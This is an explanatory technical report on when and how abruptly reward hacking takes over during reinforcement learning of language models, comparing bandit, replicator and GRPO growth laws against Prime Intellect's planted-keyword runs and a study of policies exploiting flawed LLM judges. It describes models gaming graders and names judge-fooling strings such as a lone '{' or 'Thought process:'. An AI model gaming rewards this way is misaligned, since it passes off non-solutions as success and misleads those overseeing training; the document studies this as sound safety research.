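# Where bandit and population-genetic models of language-model reinforcement learning break down

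## The simple models and what they predict about delay and abruptness

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces many answers, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that runs unit tests, a checker that compares a final number with a reference, or a second language model acting as judge. Graders make mistakes, and some answers earn reward only because of those mistakes. Examples include code that recognizes the visible test cases and prints the expected outputs, and a bare assertion that a judge model wrongly marks as a solution. Behavior that earns reward without doing the intended task is called an exploit or reward hack, and training strengthens it as it does anything else that scores well.

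The timing of exploits is harder to understand than their existence. An exploit can appear in one answer in a thousand for many training steps, then in most answers within a few dozen more. Two simple models describe this pattern: the bandit model treats the language model as a gambler choosing among slot machines, and the population-genetic model treats the exploit as a fitter type spreading through a population. Both leave out almost everything about neural networks, but they make definite predictions about how long the exploit stays rare and how suddenly it takes over.

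### How one training step works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and this distribution over responses is called its policy. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) describes the usual training step: draw a batch of prompts, sample several responses to each, score every response, convert the scores into advantages, and update the weights. Each sampled and scored response is called a rollout.

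The update works through gradients. For each rollout $y_i$ to a prompt $x$, calculus gives the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$ so that this rollout becomes more probable. The training step adds up those directions over a group of $G$ rollouts, each multiplied by its advantage $A_i$:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. The step makes rollouts with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. Methods of this type are called policy gradient methods.

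The raw reward could serve as the advantage, but that is wasteful. If every response scores between 0.8 and 1, the update pushes all of them up and the useful signal lies in small differences. It is better to ask how a rollout did compared with what one should expect on that prompt. Older methods train a second network, a critic, to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now the common choice for language models, does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each against the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

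$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

A successful rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group succeed. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If four of the eight succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

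Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the mean lowers the noise without changing the expected update when a response's reward depends on that response alone. They then turn to rewards for which this fails. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the expected update, which matters a good deal for rare exploits. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *F-GRPO* that if all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. An exploit that appears in no rollout gets no reinforcement.

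### One exploit arm and one ordinary arm

In the bandit model, named after an old term for a slot machine, the policy picks among a fixed set of separate options, called arms, each with a fixed average reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give two reasons for applying this model to language models, even though they write thousands of words. The reward usually arrives only after the whole response, so the response counts as one decision, and the enormous number of possible texts tend to fall into a few recurring ways of solving a problem.

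Some empirical evidence also supports the bandit model. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted a model's solutions to arithmetic and mathematics problems into patterns and compared how often the model used each pattern before and after training. Training moved the model toward patterns that already had high success rates, while the success rate of a given pattern sometimes barely changed. This matches a bandit, in which learning changes how often each arm is chosen but not the arm's success rate.

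The smallest version has two arms. The policy chooses the exploit with probability $p$ and the ordinary behavior with probability $1-p$, and the exploit has a reward that is higher by $\Delta$. The same setup can describe a large population in which a fraction $p$ belongs to a type that leaves more offspring. Rad and colleagues make this comparison explicitly and describe GRPO as a form of natural selection among modes of answering.

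It helps to track the log-odds of the exploit, $L=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of $p$. The log-odds are −6.9 at $p=0.001$, 0 at $p=0.5$ and 2.2 at $p=0.9$. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in $p$ that is steep in the middle, so part of the suddenness on a graph of $p$ comes from the choice of axis. The rest comes from the growth law, which depends on the training algorithm.

### Three growth laws

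The standard rule for selection in a population is the replicator equation. A type's share grows in proportion to the share itself times its advantage over the population's average:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

Here $f_i$ is the fitness of type $i$, which in this case means its reward, and $\bar f$ is the average over the population. With two types, the exploit beats the average by $(1-p)\Delta$, so $dp/dt=p(1-p)\Delta$. Dividing by $p(1-p)$ converts this into log-odds, and the $p$ drops out:

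$$\frac{dL}{dt}=s$$

The constant $s$ is the selection coefficient, the amount by which the log-odds of the exploit rise per training step. It equals the reward gap $\Delta$ times the learning rate. An exploit with initial rate $p$ reaches one half after $\frac{1}{s}\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ training steps, which grows only as $\log(1/p)$.

The natural policy gradient is a training method that follows this law. It measures step size by how far the output probabilities move rather than how far the weights move. Rad and colleagues derive it from an update that raises expected advantage while penalizing departure from the current policy. This update multiplies each arm's probability by an exponential of its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A rare arm gets the same multiplier as a common arm with the same advantage.

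Ordinary gradient training does not do that. Give each arm one adjustable number, its logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the usual softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the sum). Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, write out what follows: each arm's logit moves at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the mean. The exploit's logit therefore rises at $p\cdot(1-p)\Delta$ and the ordinary arm's falls at the same rate. Absorbing the constant $2\Delta$ and the learning rate into the unit of time gives

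$$\frac{dL}{dt}=p(1-p)$$

The extra factor has a plain meaning. A behavior that appears once in a thousand rollouts also gets its push only once in a thousand rollouts. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, describe the softmax update accordingly, as a replicator-style update rescaled by the current policy. Integrating from an initial rate $p$ to one half gives a delay of

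$$T=\frac{1-p}{p}-\frac{p}{1-p}+2\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

and for small $p$ the first term, roughly $1/p$, swamps the rest.

GRPO falls between the two when groups are large and the exploit is the only behavior that pays. The group's mean reward is then $p$ and its standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *SPPO* (2026) gives the resulting advantages in closed form: $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a rewarded rollout and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for an unrewarded one. At $p=0.001$ those are 31.6 and −0.03. The exploit still gets its push only once in a thousand rollouts, but the push is about thirty times stronger, and the product is

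$$\frac{dL}{dt}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Heckel and colleagues arrive at the same two weights, $p(1-p)$ without the division by the standard deviation and its square root with it. Rad and colleagues state the GRPO law for the share itself, which changes in proportion to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, and solve it exactly. The quantity $(2p-1)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ moves in a straight line, by half a unit per unit of time. The delay from $p$ to one half is therefore

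$$T=2\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\right)$$

or about $2/\sqrt p$ when the exploit is rare.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that GRPO maximizes an order-preserving rescaling of the probability of success, so the objective still favors a higher probability of success. With two arms and enough time, all three laws end with the probability of the exploit near 100%, but they follow different paths to that point.

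### The numbers

The figures below are illustrations calculated from the formulas above, not measurements from a training run. Comparisons across rows mean little because the time unit absorbs the learning rate, but the ratio of waiting time to takeover time within a row is meaningful.

| Growth law | 0.1% to 10% | 0.1% to 50% | 10% to 90% | 0.01% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator, s = 0.1 | 47 | 69 | 44 | 92 |
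| Plain softmax gradient | 1,000 | 1,013 | 27 | 10,017 |
| GRPO, large groups | 58 | 63 | 11 | 200 |

The takeover is defined here as the exploit's rise from 10% to 90%, and abruptness as the length of the wait before the takeover divided by the length of the takeover itself. Under the replicator equation, the exploit takes 47 steps to reach 10% and another 44 to reach 90%, which is not sudden. Under the plain gradient, the wait is almost forty times as long as the takeover, and under large-group GRPO it is between five and six times as long. The models' predictions about abruptness therefore differ widely even before any complications are added.

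If the exploit starts out ten times rarer, the delay grows by 23 steps under the replicator, roughly triples under GRPO, and grows tenfold under the plain gradient. The takeover itself lasts exactly as long as before in every row, because each law depends only on the current value of $p$.

Under the plain gradient, a behavior that was present all along can produce a very sharp rise in a training curve, even though its log-odds were climbing the whole time. A sharp rise is therefore not evidence that the model has just discovered something. The behavior can also be growing while the curve looks flat near zero, because at $p=0.001$ an evaluation of 200 responses contains no example of the exploit about four times in five.

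The growth law under GRPO also depends on how the update is modeled. Heckel and colleagues analyze GRPO's advantages inside an idealized update that penalizes departure from the current policy, like the one behind the replicator equation. The log-odds then rise at a rate of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, fastest when the exploit is rarest. Going from 0.1% to one half takes 1.5 time units and the takeover takes 1.9, so there is hardly any flat phase. But this assumes unlimited rollouts, in which even the rarest success is always present. When they account for the number of rollouts needed to find a success, a delay of order $1/\sqrt p$ returns.

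### Small groups, Adam and a third arm

Real groups are small, often eight or sixteen rollouts. At $p=0.001$, a group of eight contains the exploit less than one time in a hundred, and when it does, the exploit is almost always alone. Its advantage is then 2.65, as in the example above. It would also be 2.65 at one in a million, so the value of 31.6 from the large-group formula never occurs. The exploit gets a push of fixed size with a frequency proportional to $p$, as with the plain gradient, and the delay goes back toward $1/p$. When the GRPO update is averaged over groups of eight, the exploit takes about 390 time units to go from 0.1% to one half, instead of 63, and the takeover takes about 13.

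The pushes are also noisy, because when only one rollout in the group succeeds, that rollout is the only evidence of what to reinforce. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) works out this point in terms of signal and noise. The update reinforces whatever else the rollout contained along with the exploit.

The $1/p$ pattern appears in practice. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model with groups of eight against judge models with known flaws. They dated the onset of exploitation to the first of two consecutive evaluations in which the share of exploiting responses was at least five percentage points above its starting level. Over twelve runs, the onset step was almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of rewarded exploits expected per step at the start, with a slope of −1.03 on logarithmic axes. They explain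 this by proposing that onset takes a roughly fixed number of rewarded exploits. The small-group law implies nearly the same thing. If the log-odds rise at a rate proportional to $p$, each rewarded exploit raises them by a fixed amount, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's initial rarity.

The optimizer complicates these predictions further. Most language-model training uses Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If the exploit supplied the only gradient, this division would cancel much of the dependence on $p$ and bring the plain gradient closer to a constant rate. In a real run, the same weights also receive gradients from ordinary learning, which set the divisor, so more of the dependence on $p$ survives. How much more varies with the run, so none of the three laws is likely to hold exactly.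 Clipping, GRPO's cap on how far one update can move a probability, seems less important, because Rad and colleagues find that for small steps it doesn't change the leading term of the dynamics.

The $1/p$ delay also depends on there being only two arms. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* that with $K \ge 3$ arms, the plain gradient can need at least on the order of $p^{-(K-1)}$ steps to bring up a best arm that starts at probability $p$. With three arms and $p = 0.001$, that is on the order of a million steps, compared with a thousand under the two-arm formula. The extra delay comes from a second-best arm that starts out more common than the best one. In an example from Mei and Osband, three arms have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The second arm's logit initially climbs more than four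 times as fast as the first arm's because the policy samples it more often. The policy shifts toward the second arm and takes over 7,000 iterations to move away from it. Under the replicator equation, the best arm would have gained on the second-best from the first step.

### Chance

The results above describe averages, but a rare exploit depends on single events, starting with its first appearance. The chance that at least one of $M$ rollouts shows it is $1-(1-p)^M$, or about $Mp$ when that is small. With 256 rollouts per step and $p=0.001$, the exploit appears in about 23% of steps and the average wait is between four and five steps, which is negligible next to the delays in the table. With $p=10^{-6}$, the average wait is about 3,900 steps, but the exploit appears within about 410 steps in one run in ten and has still not appeared after 9,000 in another one in ten. Runs with identical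 settings can therefore differ widely in onset by chance alone.

The exploit may also appear and then die out. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a single new mutation with a small advantage $s$ survives with a probability of only about $2s$, because its first few carriers may leave no offspring by chance. Motoo Kimura's 1962 formula covers any starting share $p$. In a population of $N$ individuals with one gene copy each, the probability of eventual takeover is $(1-e^{-2Nsp})/(1-e^{-2Ns})$. With $s=0.1$ and $N=1000$, a single copy succeeds about 18% of the time and a group of ten about 86%. This result applies only partly to language models. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes a setting where it applies almost literally, in which models train on text sampled from earlier models and a word form missing from one batch can vanish for good. A policy under reinforcement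 learning still gives the exploit some small probability when no rollout shows it, though that probability can fall. Plyusov and colleagues show that when the sampled responses earn reward on balance, the update lowers the logits of the responses the sample missed. Rad and colleagues treat this sampling noise as the counterpart of genetic drift and find that it shrinks with the square root of the group size. An exploit that becomes less likely early in training is therefore delayed more often than eliminated, but the two can look the same in a training run of limited length.

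### Assumptions and predictions

The predictions rest on four simplifications.

- The arms are separate. Reinforcing one behavior affects another only by taking probability from it, and every arm exists from the start. Rad and colleagues note that in this model an arm with zero probability stays at zero forever.
- There is one prompt. Real training mixes thousands that share the same weights, and Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, find that learning to solve some problems can lower the probability of correct solutions to others.
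- Rewards are fixed. The grader pays the same for the exploit at step 1,000 as at step 1, and nobody repairs it in between.
- The payoff is all or nothing. A rollout contains the exploit or it doesn't, with no half-finished version that earns part of the reward.

The basic versions also omit the common penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that with such a penalty, GRPO's success probability follows an iteration that depends on the starting model's success rate. If the probability converges, it converges to a fixed point of that iteration, so a takeover need not be complete.

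Under these simplifications, the models predict the following for controlled training runs.

1. *A flat phase, then acceleration.* The exploit's share stays near its initial rate, the share of rollouts that show it before training, and then rises faster and faster until it passes one half. The contrast is mild under the replicator equation and extreme under the plain gradient.

2. *Rarer means later.* Onset moves back as the initial rate falls, by $\log(1/p)$, $1/\sqrt p$ or $1/p$ depending on the law. This holds only with everything else equal. *SimHack* (2026) reports policies with a higher initial hacking rate in which hacking nevertheless took longer to become dominant, and the same policy reaching onset at very different times under different training recipes.

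3. *A steady rise.* With two arms, an exploit that pays more than the alternative gains log-odds at every step on average. Dips should look like sampling noise, and a long decline would count against the two-arm model.

4. *One lasting winner.* When several exploits compete, one ends up with nearly everything and keeps it. Which one depends on the law. Under the replicator equation it is the exploit that pays best, however rare it was at the start, and exploits that pay equally keep their relative shares. Under GRPO, as Rad and colleagues and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) both show for idealized cases, the initially likelier of two equally paid arms takes all.

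5. *A fixed selection coefficient.* The log-odds rise by the same amount per step from the first step to the last, so that a plot of them against training steps is a straight line. Only the replicator equation predicts this. Under the plain gradient and GRPO, the line should steepen until the exploit reaches one half and then flatten.

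## A planted keyword reward: the case closest to a single arm

A fair test of the two-arm model needs an exploit that a program can recognize without error, that always pays the same, and that the language model already produces now and then. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs of this kind. Prime Intellect, a company that offers reinforcement learning as a hosted service, trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open-weight model, for 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step. A typical prompt asks for a short text about the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences, all in lowercase, without commas, and with the word "energy" at least twice. A program checks such constraints and computes a visible score $v$ between 0 and 1. The reward also contains a hidden bonus $h$, which is 1 if the response includes a planted word such as "silver" and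 0 otherwise:

$$r=(1-w)\,v+w\,h$$

The prompt never mentions the bonus, and Prime Intellect does not report the value of the hidden weight $w$.

This is nearly a textbook bandit. The word is either in the response or not, so the hack can't be partly complete. The grader never changes, and the model has some chance of writing the word from the start. To compare different words, Prime Intellect even reduced the training set to one prompt, which asked for a story about an ancient forest with no other constraints. The arm still differs from a textbook one because it is a set of responses, since a huge number of different stories can contain the word.

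### Six words and three delay laws

Each word had its own run, in which only that word earned the bonus. Onset is the step at which half of the rollouts contain the word. The last three columns of the table are this report's own calculations. They apply the three delay laws to the reported initial rates, with the time unit chosen so that each law gives the observed 11 steps for "forgotten".

| Word | Initial rate | Observed onset | Replicator | GRPO, large groups | Plain gradient |
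|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 29 | 88 | 431 |

A sixth word, "whisper", started at 83.59% and was past the threshold before training began.

Rarer words took longer, as all three laws predict, and even "Tuesday" was on its way to taking over. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows a hack without preventing it. Its description of how the delay depends on the initial rate is harder to accept. It calls the relation log-linear above an initial rate of about 1%, with each doubling of the rate saving three to five steps, and says that it flattens below that. But "whisper" needed no training to pass the threshold, so only two words support the line above 1%. Below 1%, the delays grow much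 faster than a logarithm. Extending the line at five steps per doubling would put "copper" at step 30 and "Tuesday" at step 35, but they took 45 and more than 100. The only flat stretch is the single step between "ocean" and "copper".

The same problem appears in the selection coefficients. If the log-odds rose at a constant rate within each run, that rate would be 0.22 per step for "forgotten" and 0.23 for "midnight", but 0.12 for "ocean", 0.13 for "copper" and 0.06 for "Tuesday". The replicator equation gives all five words the same value, because they all earn the same bonus.

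The plain gradient errs in the other direction, predicting that "copper" takes twenty times as long as "forgotten" when the observed ratio is about four. The square-root law comes closest over the whole range. It implies a slope near −0.5 when onset is plotted against initial rate on logarithmic axes. The measured slope is −0.47 for the four words in the table that reached 50%, and −0.55 if "Tuesday" is included with its onset set to step 100. In the judge-model runs of Lyu and colleagues, the slope was −1.03.

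This result is surprising because the square root comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, and these runs may not have done that. According to Prime Intellect's documentation, its trainer by default computes the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, with no division. This variant, known as Dr. GRPO, should follow the plain law. The post does not say whether the keyword runs used the default.

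Another trainer setting might explain the pattern. Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations* says that the trainer discards rollouts with zero advantage by default, and its example configuration uses eight rollouts per prompt. According to Prime Intellect's page on algorithms, the loss is averaged over the tokens that count toward it. If the keyword runs used these settings, and forest stories' rewards differed only because of the keyword, a batch with "copper" in one group and not in the other fifteen would be averaged over that one group alone. The update would then be of similar size at every step in which the word appeared, and the growth rate would depend on how often a batch contained it. At the initial rates, a batch of 128 contains "forgotten" nearly always, "midnight" 87% of the time, "ocean" 45%, "copper" 33% and "Tuesday" 18%. The selection coefficients fall in roughly the same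 way. Growth would then resemble the replicator equation when the keyword's frequency is above about 1%, and the plain gradient when it is far below that. This is an inference from software defaults, and a run that logged the discarded groups could test it.

### How much the table can bear

All six initial rates are multiples of 1/640 to within rounding, and 640 is five batches of 128. If the rates come from 640 samples, which is again an inference, then "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.87%, so the order of the three rarest words is uncertain.

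Larger samples would help here because the word takes little compute to generate, but rare exploits are generally hard to measure. EleutherAI, a research group, tried importance sampling, which alters the start of the response to make the exploit more likely and then corrects for the alteration. Early in training, this method underestimated the exploit's absolute rate by orders of magnitude.

Sampling error in the initial rates can't explain the replicator equation's poor fit, though. At the rate of increase seen for "forgotten" and "midnight", "copper" would have to start at about 1 in 25,000 to need 45 steps, and the chance of seeing it twice in 640 samples would then be roughly one in 3,000. The plain gradient has a similar problem with "midnight", which would have to start near 4.5%, or about 29 occurrences in the sample instead of ten.

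Variation between runs is a more serious worry, because Prime Intellect seems to report only one run per word. In *SimHack*'s coding experiments, which repeated each of eight training recipes ten times, the median onset of five runs differed from that of the other five by 24% on average. If the variation here is similar, the one-step gap between "ocean" and "copper" is meaningless. The gap between "copper" and "Tuesday" is harder to dismiss because it is more than a factor of two.

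The words also differ in how well they fit the story, not just in their initial rates, since "copper" suits a forest story and "Tuesday" does not. *Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer to changing the starting tendency alone. It fine-tuned models that had not learned to cheat in reinforcement learning on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating, and this strongly influenced the reinforcement learning that followed. The experiment supports the general link between starting tendency and hacking, but it does not distinguish between the delay laws.

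### The same bonus under different visible tasks

In a two-arm model, the selection coefficient depends on the reward gap between responses with the word and responses without it. For the keyword reward, this gap is

$$\Delta=w+(1-w)\,(v_{\text{with}}-v_{\text{without}})$$

where the two $v$ terms are the average visible scores of the two kinds of response. If the word makes no difference to the visible score, the gap is simply $w$, and the difficulty of the visible task should not matter.

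Prime Intellect tested this with "silver" as the planted word. It kept the prompts and hidden bonus the same and changed only how the visible score was computed.

| Visible score | Course of the visible score | Steps until half contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | At 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check suffices | At 1.0 from the start | 51 |
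| Average of all checks | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The hack took over sooner when the visible score was flat, at the top or bottom of its range, than when the score could still improve. The prompts were the same, so "silver" had the same initial rate in every row. Under the replicator equation, the selection coefficient in the top row must then be twice that in the bottom row, even though the bonus was identical.

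The evidence for such a neat pattern is thin. If the five runs were in random order, the three flat cases would come first one time in ten. The averaged score also rose more with all checks than with seven, so if only room for improvement mattered, the hack should have come later with all checks, but it came 19 steps sooner. The "neutral" condition of another experiment, which appears to repeat the all-checks run, took 64 steps to reach the hack instead of 58.

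Prime Intellect explains the pattern as competition for limited information. In its account, each rollout carries very little information about what to change, and the visible task uses it up as long as the model can still improve at that task. Once the visible score levels off, the information goes to the hidden bonus instead. The basic policy gradient doesn't produce this competition. The expected gradient of a sum of rewards is the sum of their gradients, so a strong visible reward adds its own term and leaves the term favoring "silver" unchanged. The competition must therefore come from something else in the training step.

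Dividing by the standard deviation would let variation in the visible score weaken the keyword bonus. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that when GRPO adds up several rewards and divides by the standard deviation of the total, a reward that varies widely dominates the divisor and weakens the signal from the others. For example, with made-up values, let $w=0.2$ and let 1% of the rollouts in a large group contain "silver". If every rollout has the same visible score, the bonus gives a rollout with the word an advantage of 9.9. If the visible score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bonus contributes only 2.4. The square-root law also stops holding, because it depends on the spread shrinking as the exploit gets rarer. When the visible score supplies most of the spread, the spread barely shrinks, and the delay goes back toward $1/p$.

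If the keyword runs used the trainer's default advantage, this mechanism was absent, but two others could have had a similar effect. Adam takes smaller steps toward "silver" while the visible task is still producing large gradients. Discarding zero-advantage rollouts also weakens the push toward "silver" when the visible score varies. With a flat score, only groups that contain "silver" are kept, but with a varying one nearly every group is kept, so the push is averaged over many more rollouts. Under all three mechanisms, the selection coefficient depends on the whole training setup, not only on the exploit.

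In the bandit model, an exploit and an honest solution can also compete as alternatives. In the coding tasks of *SimHack*, a program earns the same full reward for solving the problem as for passing a defective check. The exploit therefore has an advantage only over failures, and its lead over the average shrinks as correct solutions become common. When the researchers ordered the prompts from easy to difficult, hacking became dominant earlier than under many other orderings. They suggest that correct solutions were too rare on the late, difficult prompts to compete with the hack. The replicator equation can represent this competition. In the keyword runs, by contrast, a response can satisfy every constraint and also include "silver", so success at the visible task doesn't reduce the bonus.

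### A constraint and an instruction that backfired

Prime Intellect also tried to make the hack incompatible with the task by adding the constraint that no word may contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver". By the formula above, this should lower $v_{\text{with}}$ and slow the hack, yet the hack did better than before. According to Prime Intellect, so many words contain a "v" that the constraint capped the visible score, and once that score stopped rising, the model optimized for the hidden bonus. Under the formula, the constraint may also have been a poor deterrent because a penalty for an exploit only works if responses without the exploit usually avoid the penalty. Here, a response that already contains "have" or "very" fails the check anyway, so adding "silver" doesn't lower its score.

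An instruction in the prompt had a similar effect. The 1B model reached the 50% mark at step 41 when told not to write about metals or metallic colors, at step 51 when told it could optimize for any scoring pattern, and at step 64 with neither instruction. The 3B model reached it at step 53 with the prohibition and step 66 without it, but did not reach it within 100 steps when given permission. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely and that small models handle the "do not" poorly. If that is right, the prohibition should have raised the initial rate of "silver", which a sample taken before training would show. Permission sped up learning in the 1B model and slowed it in the 3B model, which is a reason not to read much into single runs.

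### What came along with "Tuesday"

If a keyword were a separate arm, rewarding it should make it more common and change nothing else, apart from taking probability away from the alternatives. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday" in the forest stories, nine other words it was tracking shifted by more than five percentage points. "Iron" gained 20 points, "seven" 12, and "river" and "whisper" 10 each, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model had moved from atmospheric fairy tales toward adventure stories with more specific details, where a day of the week is less out of place. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, because a copper key or copper-colored leaves fit into the stories the model was already writing.

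Population geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a neutral gene variant spreads because it sits next to a favored one. The first few stories with "Tuesday" happened to contain other words, and the update reinforced everything in them. A bandit whose arms are whole stories could reproduce some of this, but it would have an enormous number of arms, and the rate for the single word would no longer determine what happens next. Having to change the kind of story may also partly explain why "Tuesday" was so slow, but one run can't separate that from the word's low initial rate.

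### The peak in variance

Prime Intellect found that in every run where the hack took over, the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of takeoff. Takeoff is the point where the share of responses with "silver" crosses one half and stays above it. At the variance peak, this share was between 0.34 and 0.58. Prime Intellect presents the peak in variance as the mechanism behind its other findings.

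Most of this follows from algebra, because the variance of a two-valued reward, $p(1-p)$, is largest at exactly one half. Any exploit whose share rises smoothly past 50% will produce the peak at that moment, whatever the cause and whichever of the three growth laws it follows. At a share of 0.34 the variance is already 90% of its maximum, so sampling noise can easily move the peak by a step or two. The peak also gives no early warning, because while the exploit is rare, the variance is almost equal to $p$ and as hard to detect as $p$ itself.

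A high peak in the variance within groups means that many individual prompts were passing through intermediate rates at about the same time, which can't be derived from the algebra alone. If "silver" had taken over completely on half the prompts and remained absent on the others, the overall share would also be one half, but the variance within each group would be zero.

The time course is more useful for judging abruptness. Prime Intellect describes a flat phase followed by a climb from near zero to about one half over roughly 20 steps. With onsets between steps 38 and 77, the flat phase lasted about one to three times as long as the climb. This is far below the forty-to-one ratio calculated for the plain gradient, although that figure is for an initial rate of 0.1% and a rise from 10% to 90%.

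## Fourteen loopholes competing in one training run

Each keyword run had only one exploit. Real graders often have several flaws, and then it matters which exploit takes over as well as when. Lyu and colleagues deliberately set up a competition between exploits. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on math problems, and the only reward was the verdict of a second language model acting as judge. The judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and should reject anything that doesn't match, but many judges accept a lone "{", the bare words "Thought process:", or a confident statement that the answer is correct.

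These degenerate answers fall into 14 exploit families. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compiled 13 of them in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Two of the 13, single symbols and gibberish, appeared without being planted when the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against a fine-tuned judge. The policy began to earn reward with them after about 450 iterations. The researchers then wrote the other 11 to probe other judges. The fourteenth family, "Thought process:" and similar openers, comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study prompted by a training run that collapsed against a 72-billion-parameter judge.

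### Exposure

GRPO reinforces a family only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues measured both before training. The initial rate $p$ comes from 4,000 rollouts of the starting policy. The false acceptance rate $a$ is the share of 471 test problems on which the judge marks the family's typical string as correct. The product of the two is the family's exposure. Each training step uses 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, so

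$$x = 256\,p\,a$$

is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training. All exposures below are in this unit.

This policy almost never produces such answers on its own; only 19 of 174,760 rollouts fell into any of the 14 families. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with exploit strings. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They split the families into three groups and rotated these doses among the groups across three starting policies, in a Latin square, so that every family received every dose once. This design separates a given judge's acceptance of a string, which stays fixed, from the string's initial rate, which changes about tenfold.

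The experiment has 36 main runs of 300 steps with seven judges. Twenty-four of them cross four judges with three starting policies and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine more test three further judges on the hard problems, and three use a policy without planted exploits. Ten later runs tested predictions recorded before training. Evaluations are ten steps apart. Onset is again the first of two evaluations in a row that show a rise of at least five percentage points since the start, but here the rise is in accepted wrong answers from each family separately. The family that reaches onset first is the winner.

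Exploitation set in during 12 of the 36 main runs, and the family with the highest exposure won all 12. The family with the highest acceptance rate won six of these runs, and the family with the highest initial rate won two. In five runs, the winner was highest on neither rate but had the highest product of the two. Onset was also more common at higher planted doses, as expected. Across the runs with the first four judges, none of 112 chances at the lowest dose led to onset, compared with two of 112 at the middle dose and seven of 112 at the highest.

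The acceptance rate does better on the easier question of whether a family gets exploited at all. In the same runs, an exploited family had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher acceptance rate 94% of the time. The 12 winners are not 12 independent tests, because their runs began from only three starting policies. Six of the later runs each had a separate starting policy and two planted families, chosen so that exposure and one of the two factors predicted different winners. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six.

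Exposure also helps explain a result that puzzled Huang and colleagues. When they tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B directly as a judge, it accepted many deceptive answers, yet their policy never exploited it in training. The policy did exploit a more accurate judge fine-tuned from that model. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to find the first judge's flaws. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against both judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. All three policies came to exploit the fine-tuned judge, but only one came to exploit the original. Although the fine-tuned judge graded ordinary answers more accurately, it was worse at rejecting the strings produced in training.

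The measure depends on each rollout being either an exploit or an honest attempt, which fits answers like "{", but many exploits can appear in a good answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge one known bias per run, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and found that exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. Initial rate and acceptance rate would not capture that effect. Because each run had only one bias, the experiment could not show exploits competing.

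### What the timing says about the delay laws

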